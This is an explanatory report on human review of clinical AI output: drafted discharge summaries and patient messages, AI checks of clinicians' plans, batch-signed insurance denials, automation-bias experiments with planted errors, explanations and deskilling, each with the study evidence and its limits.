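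Omissions are harder to catch than invented information, because the reviewer can see and question only what is in the draft. The same physicians reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a narrative review, lists details a summary may omit, such as an allergy, an earlier treatment that failed or a relevant negative finding. The reviewer therefore has to start from the record, decide what a colleague would need to know, and then look for it in the draft.

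Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes an AI draft that correctly recorded a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. But the draft left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the oral drug to prevent infection, because of an unrelated condition. A family doctor could have concluded that the first infection still needed treating. The hospital physician rated the draft as likely to cause moderate harm, though independent reviewers later decided that it posed no risk.

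A reviewer can approve, change or reject the output, but may also need to hold it and ask for more information. Software designers easily neglect this option, and if asking a question is difficult, reviewers will approve some doubtful cases. In interviews, physicians who had used Google's screen complained that they couldn't contact the patient directly or escalate care flexibly. Vedadi and colleagues accept that a different screen might have led to different decisions.

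The log should keep the AI's original output and the signed version, along with the reviewer's name, the time, the documents the reviewer opened, the reason for any change, and the software version. If the signed text overwrites the draft, the hospital loses its only record of what the AI got wrong. This is true even for a routine letter, where some of these details may seem excessive.

### What it takes to review properly

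The preprint *From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop* (Sharma, Sharma and Sharma, 2026) defines meaningful human control as having the knowledge, information, time, authority and system design to intervene substantively. A reviewer also needs a judgment that the AI has not already shaped, which the definition leaves out. The antibiotics draft shows what happens when a reviewer lacks any one of these.

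A reviewer without competence doesn't know what to ask. A clerk could confirm from the chart that the patient had switched to an oral drug, but would have no reason to wonder what the drug was for. Gaube and colleagues add that reviewers increasingly need to know how the AI tends to fail. A physician who knows that the drafts often omit things will look for omissions.

A physician with ten seconds can read the draft but not the nine days of notes behind it. The hypothetical clinic that used an agent for prescription renewals had 865 proposals a month. Reviewing them would take a physician about 43 hours at three minutes each, or less than two and a half hours at ten seconds each. In ten seconds, the physician will rarely read as far as the hospital letter.

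Even a skilled reviewer with plenty of time needs access to the evidence. As with the renewal agent's summary, a physician who saw only the draft could not have known what it left out.

An organisation can remove reviewers' authority to reject AI drafts without changing any rule. Approving a draft might take one click while rejecting it requires a form, or physicians who reject many drafts might fall behind a quota. Gaube and colleagues say that productivity targets that reward quick acceptance undermine oversight. They also warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

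Independent judgment is the hardest to protect. A physician who had treated the patient throughout would know that the course of antibiotics was over and notice that the draft omitted this, but one who came on shift that morning would learn the patient's story from the draft. April Liang, a Stanford physician who worked on the pilot, found the drafts especially helpful for complex patients she met shortly before discharge. One draft drew her attention to a patient's anaemia, which she had not been fully aware of. However, with such patients she was also in the worst position to notice anything the draft had missed.

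How much independent judgment a reviewer has depends largely on who goes first.

### The AI drafts and the clinician signs

In a study, Google tested a version of AMIE that interviews patients but may not give them a personal diagnosis or advice. A second AI agent checks each reply for violations before the patient sees it. AMIE then writes a SOAP note and a message to the patient, and a physician who did not watch the conversation reviews both later.

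Patient actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers worked under the same restrictions as AMIE and wrote their own notes and messages. Experienced physicians then reviewed everything as though they were responsible for the patient, without knowing who had done the interview. Other physicians graded the results.

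The reviewers sent AMIE's message, edited or not, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. They did the same for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and sent 80% of the early-career physicians' messages. Reviewing AMIE's work took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. This is a useful saving, but a manager who allowed only a tenth of the consultation time for review would be allowing too little.

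The reviewers' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in four scenarios and made them worse in 13. When the reviewers edited the early-career physicians' work, they improved the diagnoses in 12 scenarios. The graders judged the reviewers' final decision to be good in only half of the AMIE cases, and they usually complained that the notes were poorly edited.

On this evidence, physician sign-off on AMIE's drafts was worth having as a check on facts but did not improve diagnosis, at least when the drafts were already better than those of the comparison groups. The reviewers consistently corrected details that AMIE had invented or got wrong. In one note, AMIE had overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Many edits also shortened AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis, which a grader may want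 but a busy colleague would gladly skip.

The patients were actors, the conversations were typed, and the clinicians had no training in interviewing under such restrictions. Vedadi and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, say the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. In a later AMIE study with real patients, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, people supervised the conversations live and never had to stop one for safety reasons. That is reassuring about AMIE, but the study did not test sign-off after the interview.

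### Stanford's drafted hospital summaries

Stanford's pilot tested drafting and signing in ordinary care, with physicians who knew their patients. The tool, MedAgentBrief, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft discharge summaries, which describe a hospital stay for the doctors who take over afterwards. Every night it drafted a summary from the physicians' notes for each patient on a 24-bed unit. The physicians received the drafts by email each morning and could use or ignore them.

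| Measure | Result, 1 August to 11 October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Physicians | 11 hospitalists (physicians who treat only hospital patients) |
| Drafts | 1,274, for patients who went on to 384 discharges |
| Discharges where the physician used AI text | 219 (57%) |
| Drafts with safety feedback | 100: 88 that physicians had used and 12 that they had not |
| Errors reported in those 100 | Omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20, invented statements in 2 |
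| Potential harm if nobody edited the draft | None in 88, mild in 11, moderate in 1, severe in 0 |
| Time spent on each summary | Fell for 5 of the 7 physicians with earlier data, by at most 2.9 minutes; not a statistically significant change |
| Average burnout score, from 0 to 4 | Fell from 1.75 to 1.20 |

These results are encouraging for a first test. The physicians chose to use the drafts more often than not, and they reported the kinds of error they found. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the researchers as saying that some drafts lacked plans for stable chronic conditions, some underemphasized important details, and some failed to convey that the diagnosis was uncertain or that there were competing explanations. Leaving out the uncertainty seems the most worrying, because the next doctor may mistake a guess for an established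 diagnosis.

The 88% figure is much weaker evidence than it looks. Even in a random sample of 100 drafts, finding no severe harm would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, or 11 to 12 patients on this unit in ten weeks. These drafts were not a random sample, because physicians gave feedback on 40% of the drafts they used but only 7% of those they didn't, and they may well have rejected the worst ones. Suppose 10% of the used drafts and 30% of the unused drafts could have caused some harm. The feedback would then show a rate of about 12%, which is what Stanford found, but the true rate across all discharges would be almost 19%. The real rates are unknown, but these are consistent with the feedback.

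The physicians could also report only the errors they noticed. The researchers wrote that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review", but an omission that a physician missed would not have been counted. The pilot therefore shows that physicians catch some errors, but not what proportion they catch or how safe the signed summaries were. To find that out, a hospital could pick discharges at random, have a physician who hasn't seen the draft list the essential facts from the chart, and compare the list with both the draft and the signed summary.

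*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), a study at the University of California, San Francisco, avoided the selection problem by using 100 randomly selected hospital stays. The graders didn't know whether a physician or an AI had written each summary. They found no difference in overall quality, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*. The AI summaries were more concise but less comprehensive and more likely to contain errors, with a low potential for harm overall. This agrees fairly well with Stanford's results and makes them more believable. But the stays were from 2019 to 2022, and nobody used the AI summaries in the patients' care.

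Physicians' impressions of the time they saved were also unreliable. TechTarget reports that nearly a third thought they saved more than 15 minutes per summary. The researchers think that revising a draft felt easier than writing from scratch, which might explain the lower burnout scores. A hospital that planned staffing around these estimates would leave physicians too little time to check the drafts.

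MedAgentBrief stayed in routine use for another six months. Stanford switched it off in April 2026, before the supplier of its patient-record system introduced a similar tool. The pilot's results do not automatically apply to the replacement.

### The clinician decides and the AI checks

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses the opposite order, with AI reviewing the clinician's work. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Each time they leave an important field in the patient's record, a tool called AI Consult sends what they have written to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green tick means the model found no concerns. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open or ignore. A red warning interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but may keep the original plan.

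The clinician forms a judgment before the AI comments on it, though clinicians can become attached to their own first answer. Penda originally considered running the AI check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take back. Penda moved the check earlier so that clinicians could change their minds without embarrassment.

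*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied AI Consult in nearly 40,000 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda randomly chose half the clinicians to receive the tool and ran it for the others without showing them its output. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, graded a random sample of 5,666 visits. During the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

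The results in the first month were much weaker. Treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Clinicians left a red warning unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who couldn't see the warnings. Penda then made the software faster, coached the clinicians, and showed each of them how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20%. Much of the benefit seems to have come from this work, which a hospital would not get by buying the software alone.

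The AI's checks were also fallible. The graders found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red warning about treatment and in 34% of those that ended with a green tick. The colours were therefore informative, but a clinician who took green as proof of a good plan would often have been wrong, and one who obeyed every red warning would have changed some plans that had no error.

OpenAI funded this study and helped to write it, and the outcome was the quality of the records as judged by physicians. A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025 and measured how often their treatment failed within 14 days. According to ReachMD, the rate was 2.2% with AI Consult and 2.0% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham reports in *AI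 clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that decisions and notes did improve.

This result is disappointing, but it doesn't show the tool was useless. A trial of this size would probably have missed a 13% fall in treatment failures, from 2.0% to about 1.7%, even though treatment errors fell by that proportion in the earlier study. It could also miss rare cases that matter a great deal to one patient. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her recognise a child's condition she would otherwise have overlooked. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery.

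In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used the same order of work at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after feedback from the AI. Physicians at the clinics saw the same patients and assessed the plans without knowing which had AI help. Other organisations could at least keep both the original and revised plans, so that anyone can see what changed after the AI's feedback and whether the change was an improvement.

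Having clinicians decide before seeing the AI output protects their judgment but saves little work, because someone still has to examine the patient, choose a treatment and write the note.

### Both judge, and a third person settles disagreements

The clinician and the AI can also reach their conclusions independently, with another person deciding when the two differ. Breast-screening programmes in Britain and much of Europe have long worked this way with two human readers. The conclusions are independent only if the clinician records an answer before the software reveals the AI's.

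The main weakness of sending only disagreements to a third person is that errors shared by the clinician and the AI go undetected. Suppose each gives the right yes-or-no answer in 90% of 1,000 cases. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree in 180 cases and make the same mistake in ten. If half of each one's errors are on the same difficult cases, they disagree in only 100 but make the same mistake in 50. The third person's workload falls by almost half, while the number of undetected errors increases fivefold. Anyone running such a scheme should therefore also examine some of the cases where the two agree.

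A third reviewer brought in to settle a disagreement may also be wrong. In the Penda study, about 1,400 visits each had two physician graders. Their agreement on whether a diagnosis contained an error had a kappa of 0.23, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Good doctors differ on many medical questions, and on those a third opinion ends the disagreement without proving anyone correct.

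This arrangement also takes the most reviewer time. It makes sense where a mistake is serious and the answer is short, as in reading a scan, and especially where the AI can replace one of two human readers. It would be a poor fit for writing discharge summaries.

### Insurance denials signed in batches

In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, a large American health insurer, denied claims. A program called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for it. Doctors then signed the resulting denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. This took about 100 hours in total, compared with about 25,000 if they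 had spent five minutes on each claim.

Cigna disputed the account, saying that PxDx was simple sorting software without AI, and that it did not deny anyone treatment because it ran after patients had received their care. Whether PxDx used AI makes little difference here, because a doctor can sign an AI's decisions in batches just as easily.

The doctors signed the denials without really reviewing the claims. They had medical licences and presumably the authority to pay a claim, but they had neither the time to consider one nor the evidence in front of them, and the software had already sorted the claims into a pile for denial. A doctor's signature provides no check if the doctor would have signed the same denial whatever the file contained.

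If a test is never useful for a certain diagnosis, reading every file wastes a doctor's time, and the insurer may do better to check the rule carefully once. That is a reasonable argument for testing a rule before launch, but Cigna's doctors were supposed to be validating individual decisions. An insurer that trusts its rule could test it against a sample of full patient files and then admit that the denials are automatic. A doctor's signature implies that someone has considered the patient's case, and may discourage the patient from appealing. Some states have since passed laws on how insurers may use software in coverage denials.

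Speed alone does not prove that a review is inadequate, because a physician who knows a patient well might properly renew a familiar drug in 20 seconds. Better evidence than speed would be whether reviewers open the source documents, whether they ever reject an output, and how they handle deliberately planted errors.

### Designing the review screen

Links to sources are the most obvious improvement, since they make statements quicker to check. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes MedAgentBrief, software that works through a patient's notes in date order, tags each new statement with the note it came from, and later turns the tags into citations. In a small pilot, *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* tested linked summaries for patients with heart failure. Physicians who relied on them often reviewed charts faster, with no loss of accuracy.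 The summaries were also well organised, so the links may explain only part of the gain in speed.

Links don't help reviewers notice omissions. For the heart-failure summaries, the AI also had to look for a fixed set of items in every chart, which might help. A reviewer should find it easier to notice an empty line beside "allergies" than a missing sentence in a smooth paragraph. This seems well worth testing with deliberate omissions.

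Asking reviewers to record their reasons gives whoever maintains the tool useful information. *Why do users override alerts* used a year of clinicians' comments on alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Two physicians and GPT-4 summarised the comments on eight of the alerts, and five specialists rated GPT-4's summaries as more complete and more useful than the physicians'. Hospitals can therefore learn from the comments without spending much time on them. The study did not examine whether writing a reason makes anyone review more carefully, and reviewers may just type "reviewed" if a reason is compulsory. Penda has better evidence for recording what clinicians do and showing it to them, although it introduced this together with coaching and faster software.

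Showing reviewers the AI's uncertainty could help them decide which outputs to check most closely. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an emergency-care agent, Decision2Care, that gives a probability for every option at each step and logs the information it used. They tested it on the records of 546 past admissions. In the half where it was most confident, its diagnosis was right 98.5% of the time, which implies about 75% in the other half, a difference large enough to be useful to a reviewer. But no clinician worked with the probabilities during care, so the test doesn't show whether seeing them improves decisions.

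A high probability can also mislead. One of the patients had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. From the patient's history alone, Decision2Care gave a probability of 0.05 to the clot and 0.89 to an inflamed gallbladder, even though surgeons had already removed the gallbladder. It reached the right diagnosis after a chest scan. A physician who knew about the operation would have dismissed the gallbladder diagnosis, but one who trusted the number might never have ordered the scan.

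## How often reviewers catch AI errors

Researchers can measure how often reviewers catch AI errors by putting known mistakes into an AI's output, asking clinicians to work with it, and counting the mistakes that remain. The catch rate, which is the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer detects and corrects, has been below 50% in most of these experiments.

### What happens to planted errors

The experiment closest to everyday sign-off tested how physicians handled AI-drafted replies to patient messages. Biro and colleagues (2025) recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician received 18 drafts and could edit them before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained a factual mistake or an omission that could harm the patient.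 According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal properly with the errors, so the catch rate was 25% to 35%. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. At the same catch rate, physicians in the invented prescription clinic would stop about three of the ten bad renewals each month and sign the other seven.

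For each faulty draft, seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent the AI's text unchanged. At least four others edited the draft but left the mistake in. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful review would have counted those physicians as careful reviewers.

In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, more experienced radiologists were better at catching AI errors. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the researchers had chosen but presented as the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the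 right rating 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that AI products in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that nobody's care depended on these readings. The experiment shows that even very experienced radiologists will follow bad advice, but it doesn't measure how often they do so in a screening clinic.

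AI can also mislead a reader by marking nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* included the opposite mistake, in which the AI marks something harmless. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without. The paper reports how often they called a scan unremarkable when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm on it.

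| Experiment | The AI's error | Right answer without AI | Right answer despite the AI's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient messages, 20 physicians | Wrong or missing information in a draft | Not reported | 25–35% |
| Mammogram ratings, 27 radiologists | Wrong rating | Not reported | Inexperienced 20%, moderately experienced 25%, very experienced 46% |
| Breast screening, 10 readers | Cancer not marked | 71% | 39% |
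| Brain scans, 9 readers | Aneurysm marked where there was none | Inexperienced 63%, moderately experienced 60%, very experienced 63% | Inexperienced 23%, moderately experienced 47%, very experienced 63% |

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether being free not to consult a diagnostic chatbot protects doctors from its errors. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases.

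Physicians given unaltered LLM advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given faulty advice scored 73.3%, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with faulty advice.

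The average probably understates how much faulty answers lowered the scores of physicians who read them. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some may never have seen an error. And if the score covers all six cases, only three of which had planted errors, the loss on those three was roughly twice the average. However, the trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap reflects the benefit of good advice to one group, not harm from errors.

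How often reviewers catch AI errors also depends on which decision is being judged. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists assessed breast images alongside AI risk estimates, some of them wrong. The wrong estimates did not significantly reduce the accuracy of the trainees' BI-RADS ratings, but they made the trainees' management decisions worse. Even when trainees had rated the image correctly, they changed the patient's management to fit the AI's wrong estimate 19.4% of the time. A wrong rating with the right management occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. A hospital that checked only whether reviewers agreed with the AI about the image would have missed most of this problem.

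### Four reasons for a missed error

A reviewer may miss an error because they defer to the AI, lose concentration when errors are rare, lack the necessary information, or lack the skill to recognise the error. These causes need different remedies. For example, a course on AI will not help a physician who cannot open the hospital letter needed to check the AI's output.

Most of the experiments are about deference to the AI. The eye-tracking study isolates this fairly well because it compares the same readers on the same kind of error with and without the AI. Working alone, they missed 29% of the cancers that the AI had missed, presumably because those cancers were hard to see. With the AI, they missed 61%. About half of the misses with the AI therefore seem to come from trusting it when it did not flag a cancer, although this is a rough estimate based on medians from ten readers. The readers'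 gaze also changed only when the prompts were incorrect. The mammogram experiment also suggests deference, but its misses can't be divided in this way because it gives no unaided ratings for the images with false suggestions.

People defer to other people as well as to AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. A consultant who signs off a junior colleague's work presumably faces the same problem, and the main difference with AI is the number of drafts to review.

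Skill is harder to separate from deference, because experienced clinicians both notice more and defer less. In the brain-scan study, the three groups of readers were about equally good at recognising a harmless scan without AI, but when shown a false mark, the inexperienced readers deferred to it and the very experienced ones did not. Experience seems to have helped readers resist bad advice more than it helped them read the scans. But each group contributed only 30 readings of these scans, and in the mammogram experiment even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. Non-specialists and junior trainees also agree more often with wrong AI outputs, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education.

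None of the experiments above isolates the effect of a lack of information. To do that, researchers would have to give reviewers the same faulty drafts with and without the patient's chart. The review of medical education reports a related finding, that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify.

None of these studies isolates the effect of rare errors either. The planted errors affected 12 of 40 mammograms, 4 of 18 messages and 3 of 6 written cases, while only about one renewal in 86 is wrong in the invented clinic. A fair test would have the same reviewers work through hundreds of outputs at two error rates.

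Experiments may overstate how often reviewers catch AI errors. Participants who see a mistake every few cases have a reason to stay alert, and Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. The mix of cases can also change reviewers' judgment without their noticing. According to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a list containing more cancers than usual may shift the point at which a radiologist calls an image suspicious.

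Several of these causes probably contributed to the missed errors in the patient-message simulation. It gives the most realistic estimate of how often reviewers catch errors at sign-off, but it offers the least guidance on what to fix.

### Why explanations do not reliably help

Requiring the AI to give reasons for its outputs has had mixed results so far as a way to reduce reviewers' deference to it. The reasons could help because a reviewer could reject an output when they make no sense.

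One common kind of explanation highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding highlighting to the prediction raised accuracy slightly, to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

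Written explanations have done better at improving diagnostic accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

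In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4's step-by-step explanations seem to have encouraged radiologists to accept correct diagnoses without making them any better at rejecting wrong ones. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the plain version 30.6% of the time. These figures give little support to the paper's conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians to identify and correct the model's errors. Part of the overall gain with step-by-step explanations came from GPT-4's greater accuracy, as it was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it didn't. An analysis that allowed for this difference still favoured the step-by-step version, so the reasoning probably helped radiologists too.

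Radiologists did worse with the ranked list. When its first choice was wrong, they followed it 63% of the time if the justification was sound and 80% of the time if the justification was also wrong. This is surprising, because medical schools teach doctors to list alternatives so that they don't settle on one too early. Perhaps a list of five possibilities gives radiologists the impression that someone has already considered the alternatives carefully.

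Explanations will probably help reviewers less than hoped. Sánchez notes that many are approximations computed after the prediction, so a reviewer who checks one is not checking how the model reached its answer. Different methods can also give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. For fluent text, Sánchez hypothesizes that checking a diagnostic argument takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. A busy physician may find the argument plausible and move on.

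On this view, an explanation is useful when it points the reviewer to something they can easily check. A box around a possible polyp does this, and so does a link to the note that a sentence came from. Three paragraphs on why the patient has pneumonia usually don't give the reviewer anything so easy to check.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Reviewers also need to keep the skills to do the work without the AI. For example, an endoscopist who can no longer find polyps unaided will not notice when the software misses one.

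Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of loss, known as deskilling, at four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced software to mark possible polyps on the live video during a colonoscopy. They compared the adenoma detection rate in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after, counting only colonoscopies done without it. This rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Among 19 experienced endoscopists, the rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 procedures) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

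A fall of six points in a few months is alarming if the software caused it, but the study was observational. Sánchez lists other possible explanations, including the season, an existing trend, and a change in the kind of patients. If staff tended to use the software on patients more likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall remained after adjusting for recorded differences between patients, but unrecorded differences could still explain it.

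A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

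| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced endoscopists during AI use was statistically significant. Their figure in the last phase, 36.3%, was better than in the first, but the difference almost disappeared after adjustment because their patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease.

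The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI in other procedures when they did the unassisted ones, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The loss could therefore be real but temporary. That would be only mildly reassuring, because hospitals that buy such software normally keep it, so most reviewers will be in the same situation as the Polish endoscopists.

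The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a real loss among experienced endoscopists. Its margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial did not count polyps under 5 mm, so it would not show whether doctors had stopped looking for them. In an earlier randomised trial that Sánchez describes, much of the software's benefit came from polyps of 5 mm or less. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything.

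Never acquiring a skill is a different problem from losing one. A before-and-after study of experts cannot detect it, because a trainee who has always worked with AI has no earlier unaided performance to compare. A proper test would involve training one group with AI and another without, then examining both unaided. The Norwegian results offer partial evidence. The software found polyps for the inexperienced endoscopists while it was switched on, but apparently did not teach them to find more on their own. There was also no visible sign that it impaired their learning, though each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial and had learned the basics without it.

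There is even less evidence that using chatbots for diagnosis keeps trainees from learning to reason independently. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that this may happen if trainees treat a model as an answer engine, but it draws largely on viewpoint and survey papers. The concern is still plausible, because a trainee who accepts a model's list of diagnoses before producing one misses the chance to practice that skill.

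A hospital can watch for lost skill among experienced staff by having them do some cases without AI and tracking their results over time. For trainees, it has to decide which skills they must show without AI before they may review its work. Otherwise it could appoint reviewers who have never done the work themselves.

### From simulated cases to wards

Experiments show that clinicians miss errors they could have caught, but the experiments are a poor guide to how many errors get through in practice. Physicians in a simulation may be more careful because they know they are being studied, or less careful because they know no patient will be harmed. They also don't know the patients, and a family doctor who has treated someone for ten years might spot a wrong drug in a drafted message that a stranger would miss.

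Some evidence from real care is more encouraging. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder. Clinicians rejected the wrong reading in about three quarters of cases, a much better result than in most of the simulations. An electrocardiogram is quick to check, and doctors learn to read one early in their training. Still, 10% of the cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants.

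Staff also use AI drafts less in practice than a simulation might suggest. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the computer logs of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system and found that overall use of the drafts was 19.4%. Errors in drafts that nobody sends do no harm, but the logs don't show whether staff checked the drafts they did use.

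Breast screening has the best evidence on outcomes. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez summarises, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with the AI. The radiologists in that trial were presumably as likely to defer to the AI as those in the experiments, and may have missed some cancers because of it, but the AI evidently helped them find more than they missed that way. A low catch rate does limited damage when the AI is seldom wrong, so a hospital needs to know both how often the AI is wrong and how often reviewers catch its errors.

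### What raises the catch rate

The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training, the usual proposal for helping reviewers catch AI errors, and still did worse when the advice was faulty. A course of this kind therefore isn't enough by itself. The trial can't show how much worse untrained physicians would have done, because every participant had taken the course.

The evidence for warning signals is stronger. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with some of the same researchers, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured traffic light and an accuracy score averaged across three language models from different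 families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That difference is about half the drop caused by faulty advice in the earlier trial, although the model and the physicians were different.

This is promising, but the planted errors may have made the traffic light look better than it would be in practice. Another language model may easily spot a planted error, but when ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, other models may well make the same one, and the light would then be green despite the error. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so their separate effects are unknown. The trial would be worth repeating with errors that the model made naturally.

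Feedback on reviewers' behaviour may help too. It was one of the changes that got clinicians at Penda, the Kenyan clinic network, to act on more of the AI's warnings. Ignoring warnings is the opposite problem to deference, but a hospital could similarly show reviewers what share of the AI's errors they catch.

Reviewers who record their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer should defer to it less, since they then have a position to defend. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Penda's clinicians and the 35 neurosurgeons all decided before seeing the AI's answer, and both groups made fewer mistakes with AI than without it. But neither study compared this order with the reverse, so neither shows that the order made the difference. Some of the breast-imaging trainees kept the right rating but still abandoned the right plan, which suggests that reviewers should write down the intended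 action as well as the finding.

Researchers obtained most of these numbers by planting test cases, and a hospital can do the same with its own staff. Regular planting might also keep reviewers alert, because it makes errors less rare, but none of these experiments tested that. If the invented clinic added ten bad renewals a month to the ten that its agent already produces, a physician would see one in about every 44 files instead of every 86. The software would have to stop the planted renewals from reaching the pharmacy, and should tell the physician immediately afterwards which ones were tests.

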